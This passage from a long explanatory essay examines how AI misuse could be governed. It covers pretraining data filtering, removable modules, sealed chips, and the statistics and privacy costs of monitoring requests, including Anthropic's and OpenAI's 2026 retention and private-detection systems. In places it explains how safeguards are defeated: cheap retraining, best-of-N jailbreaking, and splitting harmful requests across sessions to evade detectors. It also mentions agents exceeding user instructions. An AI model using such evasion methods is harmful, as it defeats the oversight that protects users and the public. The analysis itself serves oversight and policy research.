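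Removal worked much better in biology, perhaps because biology depends more on specific facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviors. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents and fails for tendencies, such as writing toxic text, that require no particular facts. Hacking seems to fall somewhere in between, since it takes some specialist facts, but much of it is careful reasoning about code, and a developer can't remove that ability from a coding model.

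A developer could instead keep the skill in the model and give only some users access to it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add small removable modules to the network, with one set for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the virology modules always learn from it, while the shared part of the network learns from it only about half the time. Deleting those modules later removes most of what the model learned about virology. In tests with up to 5 billion parameters, the resulting models closely matched models that had never seen the material. One training run with four sets of modules (for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp) can produce models with 16 combinations of skills.

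Modules also work better than filtering when labels are imperfect. When Roland and colleagues labeled only half of the training text, ordinary filtering missed the unlabeled sensitive material. The filtered models then predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as a normal model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for models whose modules had been deleted.

In principle, a provider could use attestation to prove which modules were loaded when a customer's request arrived. But someone would still have to decide who gets the cybersecurity module, and the module would work just as well for a customer who lied about being a security firm. Roland and colleagues also warn that there may be no way to cleanly separate a dangerous skill from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily.

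A classifier scan of the committed data or a sealed evaluation of the finished model can support a claim of removal fairly well, but neither proves that the skill is absent. Rathi and Radford point out that a classifier picks out text about a subject, which isn't quite the same as text that gives a model the skill. A low test score shows only that the testers failed to bring the skill out. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, the filtered models answered questions well once the prompt contained the relevant passage, so a user who can find the missing material can supply it. (Such a user could also just read it.)

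Even a perfect proof of removal would not show why the developer did it. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, points out that the same filtering can remove particular facts or historical events from a model's knowledge.

### Making the removal last

Anyone who has a copy of the weights can train the model further, so a safeguard does little to limit use if a few hours of training can remove it.

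Attempts to remove a skill after training have mostly failed to withstand further training. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier defenses of this kind failed within several hundred steps or fewer, probably because these methods suppress the skill without erasing it. Even harmless retraining can bring it back. Circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company that trains such a model on its own documents could disable the safeguard without noticing.

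Models that never saw the material resist further training for longer. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times as much as the earlier defenses. But O'Brien and colleagues call this "not a very large amount" in absolute terms, and Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the safeguard would cost less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable text.

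Maiwald and colleagues also measured the cost of recovering lost abilities in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences and can predict the effects of mutations. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. The largest became clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but stayed about as good on all others. To recover the lost ability, they then trained the models on the missing proteins. Even the most expensive recovery took only 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a standard AI chip, and cost $47 to $79.

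To put that in proportion, a common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. The original run on 315 billion tokens then took

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (3.15 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations,

while the recovery took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹, or less than half of one percent as much.

Recovery would take more resources for a frontier model, but how much more is uncertain. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their original training data to recover, but Rathi and Radford, working with text, found that they needed a smaller share. If Rathi and Radford are right about language models, the protection is relatively weaker for frontier models, where regulators need it most.

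A shortage of suitable data may protect a model better than the cost of computing. O'Brien and colleagues used research material in their attack from a project that had cost more than $200,000, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. This is somewhat reassuring about pathogens but less so about hacking, because public code and published reports of old flaws are plentiful.

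A developer could therefore prove only that a particular retraining attempt, of a stated size and on stated data, failed to restore the skill. Evaluators could run the attempt inside sealed chips, but another attacker may have a better method. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests have this limitation, and all of their defenses failed against retraining combined with a prompt that contained the missing material.

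Perfect resistance to retraining would also block legitimate users. Hospitals and universities retrain models for their own work, and nothing in the weights could distinguish a vaccine group that adds virology from a terrorist who does the same. And the resistance would cover only the skills that the developer had removed. K3.1 Pro still has most of its hacking skill, which people can use without retraining the model.

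### Weights that run only on approved chips

Developers could also leave the skill in the model and restrict the machines that run it. In the sealed-chip design by Petrie and colleagues, the monitoring processor could encrypt a model's weights so that only certain other sealed chips can decrypt them, and only with the required safeguards running. If anyone tried to open the case, the chip would wipe its secret keys. Firmware updates could change the rules, and a chip would stop working unless it installed an update every few months. The chip's owner or a group of states could write the rules.

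Petrie and colleagues suggest that one state could let another run its most advanced model this way. The second state would have private, irrevocable access, and the first would know that nobody could copy the model or remove its safeguards. In 2025 they were confident that some version of the design was feasible, though they expected early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules could be.

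This design comes closer than anything else in this area to proving something about how a model is used. A developer could show which chips can run the model, roughly where they are, and which filter screens the requests. In one of Petrie and colleagues' examples, a state proves that its civilian AI systems run only in known civilian data centers, and so not secretly in military systems. But the proof covers only the chips' location. An officer planning an air strike could send requests to a civilian data center over a network, and every chip there would still pass inspection. A filter might block openly military requests, but armies and shipping companies ask many of the same questions about fuel, routes and spare parts.

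Legitimate users lose a good deal under this scheme. They cannot adapt the model unless the rules allow it, researchers cannot examine the weights directly, and nobody can run the model on ordinary hardware. Users also depend on whoever controls the updates.

### What open weights change

Encryption protects a model only as long as every readable copy stays inside a sealed chip. A developer who publishes the weights creates readable copies that run on any machine with enough memory, including those with older, unsealed chips, and the developer has no key to withdraw. Constantin notes that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. A thief who obtains a closed model's unencrypted weights creates the same problem.

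Regulators could instead require chips to block any model without a license. Petrie and colleagues propose licenses for certain kinds of computation, but they accept that their design could govern only the frontier of AI. To stop an open model, the rule would have to cover nearly every chip capable of running it. A model of about 3 trillion parameters, like K3.1 Pro, needs a cluster of data-center chips, which regulators could try to control. But the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues studied can run on a single chip, and developers usually publish specialized biological models with open weights.

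For open weights, the remaining option is to remove the material and make the removal last. The developer has to get both right before release because it cannot add safeguards to copies it does not control. Training a model to refuse is not a substitute. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that when the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits.

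With closed weights, approved chips can enforce limits on how a model is used. A proof about a training run stays valid because the run happens only once, but a rule about approved chips has to hold every time a chip loads the model and every time the model answers. Each time, the chip's seal must be intact, its firmware current, and the right filter running. An auditor can confirm this without reading anyone's requests. But if the rule depends on the customer's purpose, the filter has to read each request, probably along with the ones before it, for as long as the model is in service.

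## Why does checking use require continuous monitoring?

A program's maintainer and an attacker can both ask the same model to find the program's security flaws, and only their purposes differ. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) uses a similar example to show why the same use of a model can be compliant in one context and misuse in another. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" and admits that restrictions meant to stop attackers have made honest security work harder.

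Harack and colleagues give four reasons why deployment, when people use a finished model, is generally harder to govern than development. First, people use models in many ways, in many places and on many kinds of equipment, and a rule that depends on context has to cover all of them. Second, checking use requires much more private or security-sensitive information than checking a training run. Third, a fairly small amount of use might be enough to create a biological or cyber weapon, so a verifier would have to look closely at a large share of what the model does. Fourth, most methods of proving that a model gave a particular answer take many times longer than producing the answer.

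Slow proofs are an engineering problem, and proofs have been getting faster. The conflict between privacy and coverage is harder to solve through engineering, because the verifier must examine much of the material that people most want to keep private.

### What a proof about an answer leaves out

Harack and colleagues describe three things that would help a verifier check inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. A data center's operator first writes an inference plan. The plan identifies the model by its fingerprint and lists the machines that will run it. It can also limit the computing used for each request, exclude topics such as biological weapons, and set different rules for different kinds of user. Ideally, the plan is precise enough for software to test every request against it.

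An inference transcript is the complete record of one exchange. A minimal version contains the model's fingerprint, the request, the answer and some metadata. A proof of inference then shows that the transcript is correct, meaning that the declared model really did give that answer to that request. In symbols, it establishes that

y = f(W, x, s) and H(W) = h,

where x is the request, s the random seed, W the weights, y the answer and h the fingerprint that the operator has published. A verifier can confirm this by repeating the computation, by trusting a signature from a sealed chip, or by checking a zero-knowledge proof. In 2025 Harack and colleagues thought that only the signatures were fast enough for use at scale.

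The equation does not include the customer's purpose, so the identical-record argument also applies to a single answer. If the maintainer and the attacker send the same x and the model runs with the same seed, both proofs establish the same thing.

An operator can make the proof more informative about purpose by adding a filter to the plan. Let c be a program that reads each exchange and returns 1 if the exchange is permitted. The operator could then prove that c(x, y) = 1 without revealing x or y, which would at least show that nobody had switched the filter off for a favored client. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists enforcing such safeguards on deployed models as an unsolved problem. But even a perfect proof would show only that the filter had accepted the exchange. If two identical requests have different purposes, a filter that reads only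 the requests must still accept both or reject both.

The plan could also reserve certain requests for approved users. Harack and colleagues suggest that states might permit defensive security work while verifying that only approved users have access to the dangerous capabilities. The proof would then show that the request came from an approved account, but not what the account holder meant to do with the answer.

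The other rules that Harack and colleagues think states could enforce in data centers are similar. They govern which models may run, how much computing each user gets and which subjects the model may discuss. Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic about such rules and expect that states could verify compliance after a few years of serious effort. They are less hopeful about agreements to share chips or technical knowledge, where they expect the risk of later misuse to remain the main obstacle even with better verification tools.

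Auditors must constantly re-verify even the narrow claim about which model is answering. Reuel and colleagues point out that a certificate linking an answer to an audited system stops matching if the provider makes any change to that system, and that providers may change their systems more often than auditors can examine them.

### Why the checker needs a history

A checker who cannot tell the maintainer from the attacker after one request can wait for the next. The maintainer will probably ask for help with a patch, while the attacker is more likely to ask about the machines he wants to break into.

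Bayes' rule shows how much it can help to observe many requests from the same account. Suppose one account in a million belongs to an attacker, and the checker sees a request that an attacker is three times as likely to send as an honest customer. The probability that the account belongs to an attacker rises to only three in a million, which is too low to be useful. Ten such requests, if they are independent evidence, multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and raise the probability to nearly 6%. Thirteen raise it to about 61%.

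Assuming that a customer's requests are independent is optimistic, though. A consultant who tests her clients' defenses sends many suspicious requests for the same innocent reason, so the checker learns little from the tenth that it didn't learn from the first. To clear her, the checker needs something that an attacker's history would lack, such as a contract with the company whose systems she is testing, but that contract may not be in the log. A long history makes it more likely that honest and dishonest customers' requests will differ somewhere, but does not guarantee it.

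A harmful project can be split into requests that each look harmless and are spread over several sessions or accounts. *Magnet* (2026), a paper on detecting this kind of misuse, notes that many common detectors assume the harm will be visible within one conversation, although the significance of an answer can depend on what the same person obtains later.

Two leading developers came to the same view in 2026, when they announced new systems for monitoring business customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that harmful intentions often become clear only when several interactions are viewed together. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* goes further and states that effective detection requires storing data long enough to compare it across time and accounts. Both companies were describing their own products, but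 they had a commercial reason to conclude the opposite, since many of their customers object to having their data kept.

Software that judges a history of requests has to keep requests that looked innocent when they arrived, because nobody yet knows which of them will matter. If it judged each request separately, it could delete each one as soon as it passed. It also has to know which requests came from the same person, so it needs information about identity as well as content. Since nearly all customers are honest, nearly all the data it keeps will be about honest people.

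Monitoring also has no obvious end date. A customer with a clean record can later be bribed or have her password stolen. Anthropic reports that some attempted misuse has involved credentials stolen from business customers, and says this is hard to detect without watching for abnormal behavior.

### Could the checker read only a sample?

Random sampling greatly reduces the work of verifying training runs, and Harack and colleagues suggest it for inference too. As in training, the operator would commit to every exchange before the verifier chose which ones to examine.

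This works well for rules about the operator's own conduct. An operator who secretly substitutes a different model will probably do so for a sizeable share of requests, because substituting it for only a few would gain little. A customer's misuse can involve a much smaller share of requests.

Let p be the share of requests that the verifier inspects and k the number of harmful ones. Each harmful request escapes inspection with probability 1 − p, so all of them escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that the verifier sees at least one is therefore

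1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With 1% of requests inspected and ten harmful ones, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Other cases look like this:

| Harmful requests | Chance of seeing at least one if the verifier inspects 1% | Share the verifier must inspect for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 0.3% |

A few thousand random checks are enough to expose a developer who falsifies 1% of a training computation of any size, because the number of false entries grows with the computation. The number of harmful requests, however, can stay the same as total use grows. If a model answers a billion requests and ten are harmful, an inspector would have to check about 260 million at random to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten.

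The formula also overstates the verifier's chances, because it assumes that she recognizes a harmful request when she sees one. If the project is recognizable only to someone who sees at least two of the ten requests together, inspecting 1% of all requests gives her about a 0.4% chance of detecting it. To have a 95% chance, she would need to inspect about 39%.

She could instead sample customers and read everything that a random 1% of accounts send. This keeps each sampled customer's history intact, but an attacker with a single account has a 99% chance of not being sampled.

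The best argument for sampling is that it might deter people without catching most of them. Tax inspectors audit only some returns, and the prospect of a fine keeps many other taxpayers honest. In a simple expected-value calculation, someone who faces a 9.6% chance of exposure should give up if the penalty is more than about nine and a half times the gain. A company with a valuable contract to lose might well face a penalty that large. Someone using a stolen account does not, because the penalty may fall on the owner. Deterrence is also not enough for biological weapons, because even one success would be intolerable.

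Delaying inspection is another way to reduce how much is read. Harack and colleagues suggest that states might agree to a delay between an exchange and its inspection, for example to protect recent military secrets. An operator could similarly keep encrypted logs that investigators open only after an attack. This would require continuous recording but very little reading, and it might be enough to find out who was responsible. It would not prevent the attack, because that requires a person or a program to read the requests while there is still time to act on them.

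### A million false alarms

Software can read everything, but relying on it to catch the worst kinds of misuse is difficult because they are presumably very rare and even an excellent detector makes mistakes.

Take a billion requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Suppose the detector catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the innocent ones. It will then flag

- 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 harmful requests, and
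- 0.001 × 999,999,000 ≈ 1,000,000 innocent ones.

Only about one alert in a thousand is genuine, because the odds of harm start at about one in a million. An alert is very strong evidence, but by Bayes' rule it multiplies those odds by only 990.

United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that users were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. At that rate, a billion requests would take less than ten hours, and the detector would produce 2.5 million false alarms a day. If a human reviewer needed two minutes for each, clearing them would take more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days.

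These figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how common the misuse is. If a million of the billion requests were harmful, about half of the alerts would be genuine and the same detector would be quite useful. Continuous monitoring may therefore work tolerably well against common abuses such as fraud, but produce too many false alarms about weapons to be useful there.

The harm from false alarms also depends on what happens after an alert. If it only triggers another automatic check, a million false alarms may do very little harm. If it blocks the request, a million honest people don't get their answers. If it sends the conversation to human review, employees read a million innocent private conversations to find 990 harmful ones. Security researchers and virologists would presumably get far more than their share of false alarms. When OpenAI introduced its trusted-access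 program, it warned that its safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while it was still adjusting them.

The false-positive rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one in a million, for half of the alerts to be genuine. A second detector could in principle achieve this if it were as accurate as the first and made entirely independent mistakes. It would then reduce the million false alarms to about 1,000 and keep about 980 of the harmful requests.

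But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. The maintainer's request to find flaws looks alarming even though it comes from an honest person, and a second program reading the same text will probably flag it too. To do better, the second program needs different information, such as the customer's earlier requests, her employer or who owns the code. A checker who wants fewer false alarms about innocent people therefore has to learn more about them, which may be the strongest pressure toward surveillance.

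### What providers can already monitor

Much of the technology for continuous monitoring already exists. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examines 20 mechanisms for governing AI at the point of use. Six monitor what a system is doing, seven verify claims about it, and seven restrict it. Ansari finds that major providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them commercially. For example, providers count the tokens in each request, tie requests to authenticated accounts, filter answers, limit how fast a customer can send requests, and suspend access. OpenAI also keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and the standard period on Google's Vertex AI platform is 90 days.

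Ansari notes that a mechanism can have a commercial base without being a working system of governance. A provider may be able to filter answers without having shown a regulator that it filters all of them. Running inference in sealed hardware and proving it in zero knowledge would let an outsider trust a provider's monitoring without seeing the traffic, but both are among the five mechanisms that have no commercial base in production.

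None of the 20 establishes a customer's purpose. Ansari considered a candidate called "intent-verified delegation chains" but left it out because no provider in the study offered it and at most one academic source supported it.

Ansari also rates the 20 mechanisms against different opponents. Thirteen are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, and three against a user with the resources of a state. None is adequate against a state that deploys the model itself, though three give partial protection: attestation from sealed hardware, signed records of the tools that a model uses, and rate limits.

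The main reason is that most of the mechanisms work only on a cooperative provider's platform, and a state can run a model on its own machines. The three partial ratings may also be slightly too high. Ansari credits rate limits because a deployer must still go through a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a state with enough data centers of its own would not need to. The ratings are also largely one person's judgment. A second rater checked how ready seven of the mechanisms were, agreed on five, and differed by one step on the other two.

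Ansari gives a further reason to monitor use, unrelated to its purpose. A model can become more capable after training if its operator uses more computing power for each answer or connects it to tools and a lasting memory. The EU's training threshold misses these gains. A regulator could learn a good deal about them from usage meters without reading anybody's requests. This is much less intrusive than checking purposes, and providers already collect most of the figures for billing.

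### Why requests are more private than training runs

Inspecting a training run mainly threatens a company's secrets, while inspecting requests exposes its customers, most of whom have no part in any agreement between the developer and a regulator. Ansari argues that privacy becomes more contested when inspection moves from the developer's computation to an individual's query. Many of these queries are personal. According to United Nations University, more than 70% of ChatGPT use in mid-2025 was unrelated to work.

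Ansari considers a regime that monitors requests legally closer to the surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. It is unclear whether privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would allow as much monitoring as effective enforcement needs, and the answer may differ between countries. A single request can also involve several countries. A customer in one may use a company based in another, whose data center is in a third and runs on chips from a fourth.

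Ansari nevertheless regards bank transaction monitoring as the closest existing model for governing use. Banks check their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions to the authorities, under international standards that more than 200 jurisdictions have adopted over about thirty years. This shows that companies can monitor an enormous number of small events on a government's behalf. But banking is a better guide to how such a system could be organized than to how it would affect privacy, because a payment record contains an amount, a date and two names, while a conversation with an AI model may contain a medical history or a draft patent.

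Ansari thinks monitoring use is in some ways politically easier than monitoring training, because governments can borrow institutions from finance, telecommunications and medicine. It is also harder in one way, because asking a model a question is an ordinary activity, and people who support inspections of large AI companies may not want their own questions inspected. Many governments cannot avoid this problem by regulating training instead, because most training capacity is in a few countries. Deployment is the only stage at which these governments have any real influence.

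Reuel and colleagues warn that some ways of verifying what AI chips are doing could allow far-reaching monitoring and control of those chips. One safeguard they suggest is to design the system only for voluntary verification, so that the owner releases data when it wants to prove something and a regulator has no remote access. This suits a developer who wants to prove that one training run stayed under a limit, but it works much less well for checking a rule about use, because the verifier learns nothing about the exchanges an operator chooses not to release.

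Sealed hardware might let a program check every request without showing it to the provider or the regulator. Ansari accepts that this could in principle keep queries private, but notes that no regulatory framework yet exists to require it.

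## Can misuse be detected without anyone reading customers' data?

Many businesses use AI models under zero data retention, a provider's promise not to keep prompts and responses after processing a request. A provider that keeps this promise has no past requests to search for misuse. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly about whether providers could still keep it as models became more capable. Their dispute is a fair test of the claim that checking use leads to surveillance, because both companies wanted to catch misuse and stood to lose customers if their staff saw too much customer data.

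### Thirty days of logs

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping the prompts and outputs of its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class, for 30 days, even for organizations with zero data retention. These models include Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but adds safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Individual subscribers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

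Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives examples of attacks that a check on single requests would miss. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the model's safeguards. If each variation has a 1% chance, the probability that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Nearly all of them look like harmless failures individually, but anyone who sees them in a row will recognize the attack. The other examples are state-sponsored espionage and campaigns to steal data and demand a ransom for it.

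By default, the rule already barred Anthropic employees from opening stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open them through a controlled process, for example after software had flagged the content, and every access went into a log that the reviewers could not alter. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its software had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

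Regulated firms still objected, mostly for reasons that better behavior by Anthropic's reviewers would not have fixed. Anthropic reports that a firm that lets another company store sensitive data may have to notify all of its own customers and rewrite contracts. Rules also limit who may see some material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. The firm's own staff have the training and clearance to review it, which a reviewer at an AI company lacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that storage by the provider is awkward to approve under European data protection law and the rules for health and financial records.

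Other customers worried about their trade secrets. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* describes companies that limited which models their employees could use and for which tasks. They feared, in part, that developers would train new models on their data, which Anthropic and OpenAI say they do not do by default for enterprise customers. This concern is separate from the one about storage, but a developer that never receives the data can neither store it nor train on it.

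In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that its retention rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. It nevertheless called retention essential for catching attacks that span several requests.

OpenAI did not follow Anthropic in requiring data retention. On August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing, presented as a way to find such attacks while still offering zero data retention. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* reports that an Anthropic employee, Sholto Douglas, appeared to confirm the next day that his company was preparing something similar. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for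 Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes the announcement as a retreat under pressure from enterprise customers.

Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero data retention until the new system was ready. For at least some weeks, these customers presumably had the powerful models without the monitoring across requests that Anthropic had called essential. Anthropic evidently did not treat retention as essential for every customer, perhaps because it considered vetted banks and hospitals a small risk, or perhaps because it needed their business.

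### Where the conversations go

OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters an example of what the company wants to detect. Someone asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each conversation could be ordinary research, but together they might be preparation for an attack. Suppose this person works for a hospital group, or has stolen the password of someone who does.

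Under Private Safety Processing, the existing filters first screen each conversation separately and find nothing wrong. The text goes into storage that the hospital group controls. Software then reads the related conversations together and raises an alert. The hospital group receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only a category and a severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff cannot open the conversations even after an alert. The hospital group investigates in its own records and, if it thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, can share some of them in an appeal. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with keys that the customer holds and OpenAI's staff do not.

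The one exception is apparent child sexual abuse material. US law requires OpenAI to report it, so the company keeps images flagged as such and has people look at them, regardless of the customer's contract.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) stores the text in the hospital group's own cloud account, encrypted with the group's own keys. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Automated systems analyze a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen passwords. They also look for AI agents that go beyond their users' instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database. Anthropic's announcement does not give the length of the window, which matters because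 the software will never analyze two steps of an attack together if the attacker waits longer than the window between them.

When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it writes a "Safety Case", which contains neither prompts nor responses. The hospital group's security team collects the case from its own storage or through a programming interface, and can feed it into its existing security alert system. The team then has to handle the case itself, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers must now staff the alert queue.

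On Amazon Bedrock, and where Google manages the deployment, the cloud company rather than Anthropic operates the safeguards and keeps all the data in its environment. Customers can also choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review, so two hospitals that both use EFS may have different arrangements.

EFS was in public beta by November 24, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). The table compares EFS with the June rule and OpenAI's system.

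| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | With Anthropic, or in the Amazon or Google cloud for customers who use those services | With the customer; a version with OpenAI storage was in development in August | In the customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses this |
| Who holds the keys | The provider; eligible customers can add their own | The customer, in the version with OpenAI storage; in the other version the customer controls the storage itself | The customer, if it chooses this |
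| What the software reads | Prompts and outputs from the past 30 days | Related interactions, over a period OpenAI has not specified | A rolling window of traffic, of unspecified length |
| Who at the provider can read the text | A few approved reviewers, for example after a flag | Nobody, except for images flagged as child abuse | Nobody, under fully automated review |
| What the alert contains | A flag on the stored conversation | For OpenAI, a category and severity; for the customer, the full alert | A Safety Case without prompts or responses |
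| Who receives it | Anthropic | The customer and, in reduced form, OpenAI | The customer |
| Who can act on it | Anthropic | OpenAI and the customer | The customer; Anthropic's role is unclear |
| Status in December 2026 | Still in force for organizations without an exemption | Early customers since August, with a wider rollout planned from September | Public beta, with Microsoft's platform to follow |

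Neither system covers ordinary consumer accounts, and both require somebody to keep the conversations. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), observes that no system can detect behavior over time without storing some information over that time. "Zero data retention" now means the provider retains nothing, but the customer may have to store conversations it would not previously have kept.

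In principle, the system could store less than the full text. To catch best-of-N jailbreaking, it might be enough to store a fingerprint of each prompt, built so that similar prompts have similar fingerprints, and count near-matches. Connecting the two conversations in Houze's example would take more, because they share a purpose but hardly any words. The system would have to store notes on what each one was about, and notes good enough to connect them would reveal a lot about what the hospital employee had been doing.

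Stored conversations can also reach people neither party intended. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* recounts how a court compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats in a copyright lawsuit brought by the *New York Times*. Under the new systems, OpenAI or Anthropic would have little to hand over, but a court could order the hospital group to produce its logs.

### What the provider still learns

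OpenAI learns very little from each alert. The company has not published its list of categories, but if there were 16, each with four levels of severity, an alert would be one of 64 possible messages. That is six bits of information, or roughly one letter of text. OpenAI also knows which account each alert came from and when. A long series of virology alerts from a pharmaceutical company would therefore reveal something about its research, though far less than the conversations would.

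It is harder to tell whether Anthropic learns anything from EFS. According to its announcement, flags go directly to the customer and no review by Anthropic employees is required. Wells Fargo, one of the banks that helped design the system, says, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." But neither statement rules out a short signal to Anthropic. Before EFS, Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention, to enforce its usage policy, and it may well still do this for checks on single requests. Nothing in the published descriptions indicates that it receives the Safety Cases, which concern patterns across many requests.

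If it doesn't, the two companies have swapped positions. In August, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. Under EFS, the customer seems to hold both the case and the alert.

Customers have to take most of this on trust. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and The Next Web noted that until it appeared, nobody outside the company could check the central claim that software traces patterns across conversations no employee reads. Late-November reports about OpenAI's privacy products don't mention the paper. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Gogia thinks the design is entirely workable, since security products have relied on this sort of derived signal for a generation. He thinks the difficulty is verifying it.

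Letting the customer hold the keys does not remove the need for trust. In practice, software has to decrypt a conversation to judge what it means, so the hospital group must either let the monitoring program use its keys or give it readable text. The group controls this access and can presumably withdraw it, but while the program is reading, someone has to be sure that it sends out only the alert.

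### Sealing the reviewer

Trusted execution environments could provide that assurance. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the team that builds OpenAI's privacy infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, sealed hardware and attestation can support strong safety checks without routine human access, and that they give stronger and more auditable guarantees than a written policy.

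Applied to the hospital group, such a system might work as follows:

1. The group, or an auditor it trusts, examines the monitoring program and approves its fingerprint.
2. A sealed chip loads the program and signs a statement of what it has loaded.
3. The group's key server compares the statement with the approved fingerprint and releases the decryption key only if they match.
4. The program reads the conversations inside the sealed area and can send out nothing except an alert in a fixed format.

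This is essentially structured transparency again, with "Does this account show a pattern of misuse?" as the agreed question. It would let customers check the promise that no employee reads the text, provided the chip is sound.

On November 25, OpenAI started testing Private Inference, which runs the model itself on sealed hardware. A customer's prompts and responses stay encrypted outside an isolated environment whose software can be verified. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the pilot involves a small group of business customers and that OpenAI is still adding computing capacity for a wider release. Private Inference is part of the same package as Private Safety Processing, and the two depend on each other because if OpenAI can't see a request while the model is answering it, any safety check also has to run inside the isolated environment. OpenAI has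 not made clear whether its monitoring software already runs there.

*OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes both companies as moving from a promise not to look at customers' data to an architecture in which they cannot look. This is a fair account of the goal but somewhat generous for December 2026, when Private Inference was still in alpha and EFS relied partly on customer-held keys and partly on Anthropic's assurances.

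Tetali lists several unsolved problems, including software updates, incidents and appeals. Every improvement to the monitoring program changes its fingerprint, so the hospital group has to approve each new version or let OpenAI approve it on the group's behalf. Updates would be frequent because attackers constantly change their methods. If the program fails, engineers can't look at the conversations that caused the failure. In an appeal, someone eventually has to read the text to find out whether the alert was right.

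Letting customers inspect the program also creates a problem, because an attacker could become a customer and learn exactly what the program looks for. The company could show the code only to an independent auditor, but then customers would have to trust the auditor.

Apple, Google and Meta already run private AI clouds of this kind. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cautions that these clouds don't offer the same guarantees as end-to-end encryption, in which only the people communicating can read a message. Users still have to trust the hardware maker, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse. Detecting misuse requires trust in the monitoring systems because they deliberately let some information out of the sealed hardware. The hardware can show customers how much information can get out, but someone still has to choose which information does.

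### Counting patterns instead of flagging accounts

A provider could give up alerts about particular accounts and study only how people use its model in general. In 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a system for doing this. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts see a map of topics but no individual conversations.

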